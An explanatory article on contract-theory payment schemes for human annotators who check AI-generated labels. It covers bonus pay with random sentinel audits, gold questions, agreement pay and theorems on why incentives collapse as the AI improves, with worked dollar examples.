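# Bonus Payments and Random Sentinel Audits for Human Checking of AI-Generated Labels

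## What is being bought when people check AI labels?

Bonus payments combined with random sentinel audits are a way to pay people to check labels proposed by an AI system. The employer randomly plants some wrong AI labels among the ordinary ones and pays a bonus to whoever corrects them. The method comes from contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party should pay another whose work it cannot fully observe. A label is whatever a dataset records about an item, such as a figure copied from a company report, the outline of a dog in a photograph, or a score from 1 to 5 for how believable a video looks. People can produce labels from scratch, but now an AI model often produces a first version and a person decides whether to keep it.

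Researchers call this arrangement pre-annotation, a term they also use for the label the AI proposes. The annotator reviews that label, and the principal commissions the labels and sets the payment rule. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026), which proposed the sentinel method, describes pre-annotation as a common workflow that the major labelling platforms support, with uses in image annotation, video tracking and text review.

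In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), for example, 2,784 online workers were shown ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a line such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" (Scope 3 means indirect emissions along a company's value chain, such as those from business travel.) The annotators chose "correct" or "incorrect", and about half of them also had to type in the right value if they chose "incorrect". To check a label properly, an annotator had to find the right row and year, then confirm that the figure covered the whole company, was an absolute amount, and was in tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent, as the rules at the bottom of the screen required. An annotator who skipped these checks could answer with one click. Annotators can make two kinds of error, accepting a wrong AI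 label (undercorrection) or changing a right one (overcorrection).

Principals like pre-annotation because it is fast. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), an experiment in which 18 annotators marked up video, found that AI drafts cut annotation time by a median of 35% for most participants.

Some checked labels are used to train models, and others to evaluate them. In *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled 12,351 videos of robots and human hands handling objects, most of them AI-generated. Three commercial models scored each video for physical plausibility and for whether it followed its instruction, and the average of their scores became a draft that human annotators reviewed and revised. Ma and colleagues then used the results to train another model to judge such videos by itself. For the 800 videos in the test set, which they used to evaluate AI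 judges, one person labelled each video, a second reviewed it, and an expert settled the final score. Presumably they thought the extra labour was justified because errors in the test set would distort the evaluation.

Labels can also feed the next round of checking. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes a model that outlines every object matching a short phrase. In the first phase of data collection, a model proposed outlines and people accepted or rejected them for 4.3 million pairs of image and phrase. The team then used those decisions to train AI verifiers, which took over much of the checking. An outline that someone accepted without checking in the first phase could therefore teach a verifier to accept others like it. A third use of labels is to estimate a statistic. Yin and colleagues test their method on estimates of the share of people who approved of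 the presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 US election, and a wrong label shifts that share.

### Effort the principal cannot see

The principal already has an AI-generated label when the annotator opens the task, and pays the annotator to check it. But the principal can't tell from the finished file whether the annotator compared the label with the table or clicked through without checking.

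Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal pays an agent, here the annotator, to do work that takes effort and that the principal cannot watch. Payment can then depend only on what the principal does observe, such as the returned labels and, where someone knows the right answers, whether those labels are correct. The annotator knows the payment rule when choosing how hard to work.

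Timing annotators does not help much in judging their work. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time annotators spent and their accuracy, although a regression that held other characteristics constant associated more time with better work. The principal also wanted the AI drafts to speed up the work, so a quick acceptance may be a good one.

The principal can tell annotators to check AI labels, and usually does, but giving an instruction doesn't show the principal whether they complied. In the emissions study, annotators went through three tutorial screens and two worked examples, and could see the rules throughout. The effort of complying also seems to matter, even when the instructions are the same. Annotators who had to supply the right value whenever they rejected an AI label rejected fewer labels, and missed more errors, than those who only had to click "incorrect".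 Beck and colleagues describe the tendency as weak, but it is what one would expect if checking is work that people try to limit.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary for managers of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, argues that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, and that requiring a human to stay "in the loop" can create an illusion of control. That conclusion rests on an economic argument about rational workers, but actual workers have other motives too. Some participants in the emissions study wrote to the researchers to say that the task itself interested them, and Beck and colleagues suspect that most were already trying hard for what was mainly a flat fee of £1.95. The claim that people never check unless paid to is therefore too strong, but a principal who relies on workers' conscientiousness has no good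 way of noticing when they stop checking carefully.

### How little accuracy reveals

Yin and colleagues describe the annotator's choice with four quantities:

- Effort, e, is how carefully the annotator checks a task, from 0 (accept the AI's label unread) to 1 (full care).
- Effort cost, c(e), is what that care costs the annotator in money terms. It rises with effort, and each further step of care costs at least as much as the one before.
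- Detection probability, q(e), is the chance that the annotator finds and corrects an AI error at effort e. It rises too, with returns that never increase, and reaches 1 at full effort.
- The AI error rate, p, is the share of ordinary tasks on which the AI's label is wrong.

The annotator knows p and the payment rule, and chooses an effort level before learning whether the AI got the task right. Both assumptions are idealisations. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies workers who misjudge how capable the AI is, which seems more realistic. The assumption that full effort catches every error is also optimistic. Annotators in the emissions study caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing slips but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules, and lack of effort probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

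Accuracy follows from these definitions in two steps. A submitted label is wrong only if the AI made an error, which has probability p, and the annotator then missed it, which has probability 1 − q(e). Multiplying the two gives the chance of a wrong label, and subtracting that from 1 gives

accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

The formula has no term for overcorrection. In the model, an annotator may fail to correct a wrong label but never changes a correct label to a wrong one.

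If the AI is wrong on 5% of tasks (p = 0.05) and detection equals effort, an annotator at effort 0.5 catches half the errors. Their accuracy is 1 − 0.05 × 0.5, or 97.5%, which is only 2.5 percentage points higher than the 1 − 0.05 × 1, or 95%, of someone who accepts everything unread. With an AI that errs on 1% of tasks, the same effort raises accuracy from 99% to 99.5%. According to the lay summary of *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, simply accepting the output of a very accurate AI "will usually appear correct".

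Those two and a half points may be worth a lot to the principal. In a batch of 100,000 labels, they are the difference between 5,000 errors and 2,500. The principal is buying the removal of these errors, p × q(e) of them per label, even though it barely shows in any one annotator's score.

Even a principal who knows the truth for 100 of an annotator's labels can't reliably detect idleness by counting errors. Suppose the principal treats more than three errors as a sign of idleness. An annotator who read nothing would make three or fewer by chance, and pass, about 26% of the time. One who worked at effort 0.5 would make more than three, and fail, about 24% of the time. (These figures are calculated from the formula and treat errors as independent.) A thousand known labels would separate the two fairly well, but somebody would already have paid for careful work on all of them.

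A second difficulty, which a larger sample does not fix, is that the principal cannot infer effort from accuracy without knowing the AI's error rate on that batch. An idle annotator produces 95% accuracy when the AI errs on 5% of tasks, but so does an annotator at effort 0.5 when the AI errs on 10%, since 1 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95.

### A worked case in dollars

To illustrate the incentives, this example uses q(e) = e, as above, and c(e) = e²/2, with money measured in dollars. Yin and colleagues use these forms for illustration and in their experiments. The principal wants effort of 0.5 and pays a base of $0.25 per task whatever the result. The target and base pay are illustrative, and the amounts calculated from them do not come from a source.

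At effort 0.5, the annotator bears a cost of 0.5²/2, or $0.125. The base pay of $0.25 covers that with $0.125 to spare, but an annotator who accepts the label unread collects the same pay and bears no cost. Base pay therefore affects whether somebody takes the job, but not how carefully they do it.

An annotator decides how carefully to check by comparing the cost of a little more effort with the expected pay it adds, where expected pay is pay averaged over the chances involved. With c(e) = e²/2, the marginal cost of effort is e, so the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 costs about half a cent. The annotator does better by adding effort while the marginal gain in expected pay exceeds the marginal cost, and by easing off once the cost exceeds the gain. The annotator therefore settles where the two are equal, and the equation that sets them equal is the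 first-order condition. To get effort of 0.5, a payment rule has to raise expected pay by half a cent for each extra hundredth of effort at that point. If expected pay does not rise with effort at all, as under a flat fee, the annotator in this model makes no effort.

The example also assumes that annotators are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a one-in-ten chance of $5 the same as a certain $0.50. Risk-averse annotators would prefer the certain $0.50, so a principal who pays them in uncertain bonuses has to offer more on average to get the same effort. Yin and colleagues allow for risk aversion in their general results but assume risk neutrality in their worked examples.

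The other assumption is limited liability, meaning that no payment can fall below zero. Without that limit, the principal could threaten to fine annotators, for example, $50 for every missed error, and fear of the fine might keep them careful at little cost in wages. Annotators who do piecework for cents cannot realistically pay such a fine, so the principal has to create the whole incentive through the payments it makes to them.

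### From gold questions to sentinels

Quality control in online piecework predates the practice of giving workers AI drafts. *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang, 2010) addressed it for Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Yin and colleagues cite that paper for the use of gold questions, tasks whose true label the principal already knows, to screen annotators, weight their labels and trigger bonuses or penalties. An idle annotator without an AI draft has to guess, and will guess wrong often enough to be noticed.

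A good AI draft removes that signal. In 2025 Bastani and Cachon called the consequence the human-AI contracting paradox, in which the pay needed to keep people checking rises as the AI becomes more reliable. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yin, Su and Li extended the result to every payment rule that depends only on accuracy, and proposed sentinel tasks as a solution. In these tasks the principal knows the true label, deliberately shows a wrong AI label, and pays a bonus for correcting it.

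## Why does checking stop when pay follows accuracy?

A flat fee gives the annotator no reason to check the AI's labels, however often they are wrong. The natural fix is to tie pay to accuracy.

Suppose the principal replaces the base pay with a reward, R, for each label that turns out to be correct. The annotator's expected payoff is then the reward times their accuracy, minus the cost of effort:

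R × [1 − p(1 − q(e))] − c(e).

A little more effort raises the detection probability at the rate q′(e), the slope of q at that point. Better detection changes the annotator's pay only if the AI's label was wrong, which has probability p, and it is then worth R. The marginal gain is therefore R × p × q′(e). Setting this equal to the marginal cost, c′(e), gives the first-order condition

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e).

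In the running example, where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, the slope of detection is 1 and the marginal cost is e. The annotator therefore chooses e = pR, up to the maximum of 1.

The factor p reduces effort because checking raises an annotator's pay only when the AI is wrong. If each correct label earns $10 and the AI is wrong on 5% of tasks, an annotator who accepts everything unread already expects $9.50 per label, and catching every error would add only 50 cents. At an error rate of 1%, it would add 10 cents.

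The table gives the reward that keeps effort at 0.5 as the AI improves, and the effort that results if the principal leaves the reward at $2.50. (These are calculations from the running example and do not come from a source.)

| AI error rate, p | Reward needed for effort 0.5 | Expected pay per label | Expected pay for accepting unread | Effort if the reward stays at $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
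| 20% | $2.50 | $2.25 | $2.00 | 0.5 |
| 5% | $10.00 | $9.75 | $9.50 | 0.125 |
| 1% | $50.00 | $49.75 | $49.50 | 0.025 |

An effort of 0.5 costs the annotator 12.5 cents in every row, and only 25 cents of the expected pay depends on that effort. An annotator who read nothing would still receive the rest. Expected pay at this effort is 0.5/p − 0.25 dollars, so halving the AI's error rate roughly doubles it. If the principal instead keeps the reward at $2.50, effort falls in proportion to the error rate, and at a 1% error rate the annotator catches one in forty AI errors.

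Paying on every label would also require the principal to know whether every label is correct, which would leave little reason to hire the annotator. Checking a random share instead doesn't change the annotator's expected pay. If the principal checks one label in 20 and pays $200 for each checked label that is correct, the annotator still expects $10 per correct label, chooses the same effort and earns the same $9.75 on average. Yin and colleagues count both spot checks and ordinary gold questions as accuracy-based pay, and point out that the cost of verifying the labels comes on top of the payments.

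Labels can improve even as effort falls. With the reward fixed at $2.50, the share of labels still wrong after review is p(1 − 2.5p), or 10%, 4.4% and 1% in the three rows, because the AI improves faster than the annotator's effort drops. At higher error rates, the drop in effort outweighs the AI's improvement. With an AI that is wrong on 30% of tasks, the annotator works at effort 0.75 and leaves 7.5% of labels wrong, so moving to the AI with a 20% error rate raises the final error rate from 7.5% to 10%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites a 2025 study by Guan and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about incentives: the machine that is most accurate by itself may not give the best combined performance, because people respond to it.

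There is some direct evidence that people work less when they expect the AI to be right. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants reduced their effort when they saw confident AI predictions. This is what e = pR predicts if annotators take confidence as a sign of a low p on that task. But effort would also fall if confident predictions simply made people relax, so the experiment is better evidence that effort drops than that e = pR explains the drop. The same participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were just deferring to it.

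This rise in the price of effort is Bastani and Cachon's human-AI contracting paradox. As Yin and colleagues describe it, the payment needed to stop a worker from free-riding on a nearly perfect AI scales inversely with the AI's error probability. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, a summary of a discussion with Cachon, says that workers put less effort into reviewing because they think a careful review is unlikely to catch an error.

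### Why the price grows like 1/p

The figures in the table depend on particular forms for detection and cost. Yin and colleagues prove the same growth for any forms that satisfy their assumptions, provided that pay is linear in accuracy (a fixed amount plus a fixed reward for each correct label). Under their Theorem 3.1, expected pay must be at least C/p for a risk-neutral annotator to work at an effort above some minimum e_min > 0, where C is a positive constant that depends on e_min but not on p. Yin and colleagues treat Bastani and Cachon's results as a special case.

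To prove it, write expected pay as a + rx, where x is accuracy, a is the fixed part and r is the total reward attached to accuracy. The annotator's marginal payoff from effort is then

r × p × q′(e) − c′(e).

Since detection has diminishing returns and effort has rising marginal costs, this quantity never increases as e goes up. If it were negative at e_min, it would be negative at every higher effort too, and the annotator would never choose to go above e_min. An annotator who does go above it must therefore face a marginal payoff of at least zero at e_min, which means that

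r ≥ c′(e_min) / [p × q′(e_min)].

This shows that the reward grows like 1/p, but the theorem is about expected pay, which could stay small if the principal offset the reward with a negative fixed payment a. Limited liability rules this out. An annotator who gets every label wrong receives only a, and pay cannot be negative, so a must be at least zero. Expected pay is therefore at least rx.

Accuracy, x = 1 − p(1 − q(e)), is never lower than q(e), because p is at most 1, and so it is never lower than q(e_min). Putting the pieces together,

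expected pay ≥ [q(e_min) × c′(e_min) / q′(e_min)] × 1/p,

and the expression in square brackets is C. In the running example with e_min = 0.5, C is 0.25, so the theorem guarantees expected pay of at least $1.25, $5 and $25 at the three error rates. The true figures are about twice as high. The theorem is useful for the rate of growth, and someone who wants the actual price has to go back to the first-order condition.

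Yin and colleagues assume non-negative pay when they set up the model, but they do not spell out where their proof uses this assumption. The divergence in Theorem 3.1 comes from the combination of accuracy responding weakly to effort and the principal being able to reward the annotator but not fine them. Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of tasks, and the principal could pay $0.50 for each correct label and charge the annotator $9.50 for each wrong one. The difference between being right and being wrong is still $10, so effort is still 0.5. But expected pay is now 0.975 × $0.50 − 0.025 × $9.50, or $0.25, the same as the base pay in the running example. At an error rate of 1%, the fine would have to be $49.50, and expected pay would again be $0.25. If the annotator were risk-neutral and could pay such fines, a better AI would raise the fine without changing the wage bill.

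The theorem does not cover rules that are nonlinear in accuracy, such as a prize for a perfect batch.

### When effort reaches exactly zero

In the running example, effort shrinks towards zero as the AI improves but never reaches it, because the marginal burden of effort starts at zero, which makes a first glance at a task almost effortless. Real checks often take more effort to start. In the emissions study, for example, the checker had to search for the right row and year.

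To allow for this, let the cost of effort be c(e) = 0.1e + e²/2. The marginal cost is now 0.1 + e, so the first bit of effort costs the annotator 10 cents per unit. If the reward is $2, the first-order condition is 2p = 0.1 + e, which gives e = 2p − 0.1. Effort is 0.3 when the AI is wrong on 20% of tasks and 0.1 when it is wrong on 10%. Effort falls to zero at 5% and stays there for any more accurate AI, since it can't be negative.

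Economists call this a corner solution: the best choice lies at the edge of the possible range, and the two sides of the first-order condition no longer have to be equal. For any forms that satisfy the assumptions, the annotator does no checking at all whenever

R × p × q′(0) ≤ c′(0).

Small raises may therefore have no effect. In this example, at an error rate of 1%, the annotator makes no effort until the reward passes $10. A principal who doubled the reward from $2 to $4 would see no response, and might wrongly conclude that the annotator doesn't care about money.

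Checking can also stop suddenly. Suppose that opening the source document costs the annotator a fixed 2 cents, and that reading it with effort e costs e²/2 dollars. With a reward of $2 and an AI that is wrong on 10% of tasks, an annotator who has opened the document gains most at effort 0.2. That effort adds 4 cents to expected pay and costs 2 cents, leaving 2 cents, which just covers the cost of opening the document. If the AI gets any better, the gain no longer covers that cost, and effort drops from 0.2 to zero. Yin and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that cost rises smoothly with effort. I think that assumption is doubtful for tasks where the annotator has to open a source or load a video.

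### Workers who can do the task themselves

An annotator may also be able to ignore the AI's label and produce one from scratch. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how often to delegate a task to an AI and how much effort, s, to put into verifying its output. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves. They receive a benefit b if the task succeeds and incur a loss ℓ if it fails.

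The worker's gain from verifying, over and above delegating without a check, is what Huang and colleagues call the verification surplus:

Φ(s) = (1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s).

Here p_a is the probability that the AI gets the task right, so the error rate p is 1 − p_a. A worker who does the task themselves gets it right with probability p_w, at a cost of C_w. Verification at effort s catches an error with probability φ(s) and costs C_v(s). The expression in square brackets is the value to the worker of catching an error, which is the difference in value between success and failure, multiplied by the probability that redoing the task succeeds, minus the cost of redoing it.

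A worker who delegates picks the s that makes Φ largest. Where some verification is worthwhile and full effort is not, this gives the same kind of condition as accuracy-based pay:

p × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ′(s) = C_v′(s).

The value of a caught error replaces R, and the new term C_w accounts for the extra work that finding an error creates for the worker. This fits the emissions study, where rejection was less common among annotators who had to supply corrections.

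Verification falls to zero when the slope of Φ at s = 0 is zero or less, which is the corner condition again. For a worker whose cost of doing the task is 2.5, and an AI that is right 65% of the time, verification is worthwhile only if the worker's ability to spot errors exceeds 0.18 on the model's scale. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 1.25, about seven times as high. Both thresholds are calculated from the formulas of Huang and colleagues, using their illustrative functions and default values. Some workers who would check the weaker AI will therefore not check the stronger one, even though their skill and honesty are the same.

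The worker's best option is to do the tasks manually, delegate them with checking, or delegate them without checking. The worker mixes manual work with delegation only when exactly indifferent between them, because for a given level of verification, their expected payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks they delegate. If delegating one task is slightly better than doing it by hand, delegating all of them is better still. A tiny change in the AI or the worker can therefore cause the worker to switch from doing every task by hand to delegating them all.

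For example, under the same default values, a worker might be unable to spot any AI errors, get 75% of tasks right by hand, and bear an effort cost of 1 per task. This worker is better off working by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time. When the AI improves to 70%, the saved effort outweighs the extra failures, so the worker hands every task to the AI and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

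Huang and colleagues describe sharp transitions among all three forms of work, but their conditions imply that verification falls gradually to zero as the AI improves and a worker moves from checked to unchecked delegation. The sharp transitions occur when a worker gives up manual work, and they depend on that straight-line relationship. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises more than proportionally with delegation, some workers delegate only part of their tasks and the transition becomes smooth. Their main conclusions about over-delegation still hold.

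There is little data behind the model yet. Huang and colleagues show how to fit it using the records of one clinician who read 38 sets of chest X-rays. The clinician matched the expert labels on all 14 conditions in 17 cases (44.7%) when working alone and in 15 (39.5%) with the AI, while the AI by itself matched them in 14 (36.8%). The clinician working alone therefore did better by only two or three cases. The fitted values put the clinician's verification effort at 0.90 out of 1 but the detection rate at only 9%, which suggests that the clinician missed errors more because they were hard to see than because of a lack of effort. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration and don't claim that it validates the model.

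### Is the lost effort worth having?

An annotator who stops checking a nearly perfect AI may be acting sensibly. Checking takes time, and when there are few errors to find, that time may be worth more than catching them.

To see how much effort is worthwhile, let L be what an uncaught error costs the principal. The expected loss from errors plus the cost of effort is

p × L × (1 − q(e)) + c(e).

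Payments cancel out of this total because the annotator receives whatever the principal pays. The efficient effort minimizes the total and satisfies p × L × q′(e) = c′(e). In the running example, it is e = pL, or 1 if pL exceeds 1.

So efficient effort falls with the error rate too. If a missed error costs $10, efficient effort is 1 when the AI is wrong on 20% of tasks, 0.5 at 5% and 0.1 at 1%. At a 1% error rate, checking at the efficient level yields a net benefit of half a cent per label, or $500 on a batch of 100,000. A principal would hardly notice losing that amount because annotators were idle. A wrong label in a large training set may well cost less than $10, but one in a small test set, or one that teaches an AI verifier to accept similar mistakes, could cost much more.

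Comparing e = pL with e = pR shows that accuracy-based pay produces the efficient effort if the reward equals the cost of an error. The principal can set this reward without knowing the AI's error rate. Suppose a missed error costs $50 and the AI is wrong on 1% of tasks. Efficient effort is 0.5, which saves the principal 25 cents in expected losses per label and costs the annotator 12.5 cents. Checking is therefore worth doing, but no principal would use accuracy-based pay to obtain it, because that would mean spending $49.75 per label to save 25 cents.

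A self-interested principal will therefore set R below L, and may set it at zero. Each dollar of a small reward on top of base pay adds about 1 − p dollars to the expected wage bill, because an idle annotator's labels are already right that often. It also raises effort by p, and each unit of effort saves p × L, so the reward is worth offering only if p²L is greater than 1 − p. If the first dollar isn't worth offering, no larger reward is, because the cost of inducing each further bit of effort rises while the saving stays the same. The table, again calculated from the running example, compares the error cost at which a reward becomes worth offering with the one at which full checking becomes efficient.

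| AI error rate, p | Full checking is efficient if an error costs at least | Accuracy-based pay is worth offering if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5 | $20 |
| 5% | $20 | $380 |
| 1% | $100 | $9,900 |

When the cost of an error falls between the values in the two columns, the annotator ought to check every label with full care, but a principal who can only reward accuracy does best by not paying for any checking. The gap widens quickly as the AI improves, because the first threshold grows like 1/p and the second like 1/p². The principal could turn the existing $0.25 base pay into an accuracy reward at no extra cost, but at an error rate of 5% this would induce an effort of only about 0.013.

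Incentive collapse does real damage in this setting, where errors are rare and each one is expensive. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reports the same conclusion from Bastani and Cachon's research. Even when people and AI working together would produce the best outcome for the organisation, a rational firm may choose something else, such as relying on the AI alone or preferring a less reliable one. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) finds the problem under similar conditions. In its model, rational behaviour falls furthest short of the best results when thinking takes a lot of effort or the incentives are weak. People then defer to the AI even when their own judgment would do better.

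The efficient effort may also be higher than pL, because checking can maintain workers' skills as well as catch errors. *Use it or Slowly Lose it* (Shumsky, 2026) studies workers who lose expertise if they rely on AI and maintain it by verifying and correcting the AI's output. If each unit of effort preserves skill worth v dollars to the principal, the efficient effort in the running example becomes pL + v, again up to a maximum of 1. This stays above zero however good the AI gets, but accuracy-based pay at any fixed reward still gives e = pR, which falls toward zero as the AI improves.

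## Can a cleverer accuracy-based payment keep people checking?

A fixed reward for each correct label gets expensive because most of it pays for labels that the AI got right. A principal could instead test annotators on selected tasks (gold questions), compare them with each other (agreement pay), or pay for a whole batch at once. Yin and colleagues argue that none of these can work at bounded cost as the AI approaches perfection. They are right about gold questions and agreement pay, and agreement pay is even worse than their model implies, but their general theorem has exceptions.

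### Gold questions and spot checks

Ipeirotis and colleagues point out that in crowdsourcing, handing out small tasks is easy but verifying the results by hand is hard. Gold questions reduce that work because someone establishes a task's true label once, and the principal then mixes the task into many annotators' work. Yin and colleagues also cite *Programmatic Gold* (Oleson and colleagues, 2011) for the practice. In a spot check, the principal instead picks finished labels at random and then finds out whether they are right. An annotator who cannot tell which tasks count faces the same incentive either way, but a gold question can be reused, while every spot check requires new expert work.

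With pre-annotation, gold questions also come with an AI label, so an annotator who accepts it without checking passes the test whenever the label is right. The chance of passing therefore equals the annotator's accuracy on ordinary tasks, 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

Adding more gold questions helps only to a limited extent, because the AI is right on most of them. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of tasks and the principal plants 50 gold questions. The AI is right on all 50 about 61% of the time, which gives idle annotators a perfect score. Annotators at effort 0.5 get one 78% of the time. (These figures, like the other worked examples below, are calculated from the running example, not taken from a source.) The principal has paid for 50 known answers, but the AI is wrong on an average of only 0.5 questions per annotator, and only those questions test whether the annotator is checking. Sentinel tasks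 avoid this waste because they are in effect audit items on which the AI is always wrong.

### Contracts built on a test

A principal who can inspect only some of the work must still decide how pay should depend on the inspection results. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for preference annotation, in which a person reads two AI responses to a prompt and picks the better one. In the paper's model, the annotator handles a share η of the items carefully and chooses at random on the rest, so η represents effort.

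An expert has to inspect many items in this setting because people can reasonably disagree about which response is better. Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would need to inspect between 100 and 500 items per annotator to tell careful from careless work with reasonable reliability. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the expert knows the true share of people who prefer each response.

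They then compare two ways of paying. A binary contract pays a base salary, plus a bonus if the annotator passes a test, such as agreeing with the expert on at least a set number of the inspected items. A linear contract pays an amount for each inspected item and averages over them. The benchmark is the ideal contract that the principal could write if effort were visible. Both contracts fall short of it, because annotators in the model are risk-averse and want compensation for pay that depends partly on luck. With n inspected items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

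1/√(I × n × log n) for the binary contract, and 1/(I × n) for the linear one.

Here, I is the Fisher information of one inspected item, which measures how strongly the chance of passing responds to effort, relative to the noise in the result. Going from 100 inspected items to 400 cuts the linear contract's shortfall to 25% of its original size, but the binary contract's only to about 44%. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can shrink the shortfall faster than 1/(I × n).

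The bonus does worse because the annotator adjusts their effort to the test. If the principal inspected many items, an annotator working well above the pass mark would pass almost every time and could save effort at little risk. They therefore ease off until they are only just above the mark, where passing again depends partly on luck. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) found earlier that a bonus closes the gap exponentially fast, but they allowed only a finite set of effort levels, so the annotator could not ease off slightly.

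*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a broader kind of test. The principal estimates the effort level that best explains the annotator's answers to the gold questions, and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. The variance of the test result again shrinks no faster than 1/√(n log n). Under the model, gold questions should also have clear answers and look like the ordinary tasks.

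To test the second criterion, Liu and colleagues recruited 90 annotators through Prolific, a platform that supplies participants for online studies. Some gold questions were real comparisons with clear answers, and others gave an explicit instruction, such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared accuracy on ordinary tasks between annotators who got every gold question right and those who missed at least one. The gap was larger when the gold questions were real comparisons. This is evidence that real comparisons better distinguish accurate annotators from inaccurate ones, but not that a bonus made anyone work harder.

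Neither paper's model includes an AI draft. Adding one changes the amount of information in each inspected item. When a careless annotator guesses at random on questions with clear answers, an item at effort 0.5 has a Fisher information of about 1.33. In the running example, it is

I = p² / [x(1 − x)],

where x is accuracy. This comes to about 0.10 when the AI is wrong on 5% of tasks and 0.02 when it is wrong on 1%. A principal who needed 30 inspected items without a draft would need about 400 and 2,000 respectively to get equally close to the ideal with a linear contract. As p falls, the information per item falls roughly in proportion, so the number of inspected items has to grow like 1/p.

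Requiring gold questions to have clear answers can make this worse. Liu and colleagues pick gold questions automatically by taking the comparisons about which a reward model, an AI trained to predict people's preferences, is most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the human choice on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. If a similar model also wrote the drafts, the principal would be choosing gold questions on which copying the draft is especially safe.

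### When two annotators copy the same AI

Paying two annotators when their labels for the same task match, without letting them talk to each other, seems to avoid the need for known answers. Yin and colleagues treat this as another accuracy-based rule, in which the other annotator's behaviour is a source of outside randomness. But if both annotators see the same AI draft, their mistakes are linked, because each can miss an error only where the AI made one.

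To see the effect, let one annotator work at effort e and the other at effort f, and suppose that anyone who catches an error enters the same correct label. The two labels match if the AI was right, if both annotators caught its error, or if both missed it. The chance of a match is therefore

1 − p[e(1 − f) + f(1 − e)].

An extra unit of effort by the first annotator changes this chance by p(2f − 1). If the other annotator's effort is 0.5, checking has no effect on expected pay. If it is lower, checking reduces expected pay, because an annotator who corrects an error will probably disagree with a colleague who missed it.

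If both annotators copy the AI's label without reading anything, their labels always match and both collect the full reward without any effort. Neither gains by starting to check alone, however large the reward is, so copying is always an equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither annotator wants to change alone. A second equilibrium, in which both check with full care, appears once the reward reaches 1/p dollars, or $100 at an error rate of 1%. Their labels always match there too, but each annotator bears an effort cost of 50 cents per task, so both would prefer the copying equilibrium. No reward makes the target effort of 0.5 an equilibrium.

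Rewarding the checker for matching a colleague who labels from scratch removes the perverse incentive, because the colleague's mistakes don't follow the AI's. On a two-option task, if the colleague is right 90% of the time, an extra unit of effort raises the chance of a match by 0.8p. This gain is still proportional to p, and the reward has to be a quarter larger than one based on the true label to give the same incentive. The principal also has to pay someone to do the whole task without the AI's help.

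The same problem affects the self-consistency check that Liu and colleagues propose for preference tasks. The principal shows an annotator some items twice and checks whether the answers match. An annotator who flips a coin matches only half the time, but one who accepts the same AI draft twice always matches. An annotator at effort 0.5 would sometimes catch an error one time and miss it the other, and so would score worse than one who accepted every draft unread.

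### The general impossibility theorem

Theorem 3.2 of Yin and colleagues covers nonlinear rules, such as a bonus that starts above a certain score, as well as the linear ones covered by Theorem 3.1. Pay may depend in any way on which labels in a batch are correct, plus some independent randomness, provided that getting another label right never lowers it. The theorem says that sustaining effort above e_min requires expected pay per task of at least

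μ⁻¹(C × log(1/p)).

Here μ is the annotator's utility of money, μ⁻¹ converts utility back into dollars, log is the natural logarithm, and C depends on e_min but not on p. For a risk-neutral annotator μ drops out, and the bound is C × log(1/p).

The proof begins by noting that, under any such rule, the annotator's expected utility from pay depends on effort only through accuracy, x. Call it u(x). Since an extra unit of effort raises accuracy by p × q′(e), the marginal payoff from effort is

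p × q′(e) × u′(x) − c′(e).

Yin and colleagues assume that this quantity never increases with effort so, as in the proof for linear pay, it must be at least zero at e_min for an annotator who chooses more than that. At e_min, the share of wrong labels, 1 − x, equals p(1 − q(e_min)). Using this to replace p gives

u′(x) ≥ C/(1 − x), where C = c′(e_min) × (1 − q(e_min)) / q′(e_min).

As accuracy approaches 100%, each further improvement must be worth more to the annotator. The proof then requires this inequality to hold for every error rate. As p falls from 1 towards 0, accuracy at e_min rises from q(e_min) towards 1, and the required slopes add up to C × log(1/p). The annotator's utility from pay must therefore be at least that large if receiving nothing is worth zero. Because μ is concave, uncertain pay is worth no more to the annotator than its average received for certain, so the average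 payment must also be worth at least C × log(1/p), which gives the theorem.

In the running example, with e_min at 0.5, C is 0.25. The bound is about $0.40 per task at an error rate of 20%, $0.75 at 5% and $1.15 at 1%. For an AI that errs once in 10,000 tasks, it is $2.30, compared with $2,500 for linear pay. The bound rises faster as the error rate falls if the annotator is risk-averse. For an annotator whose utility is log(1 + w), where w is pay in dollars, it is $2.16 at an error rate of 1% and $9 at one in 10,000.

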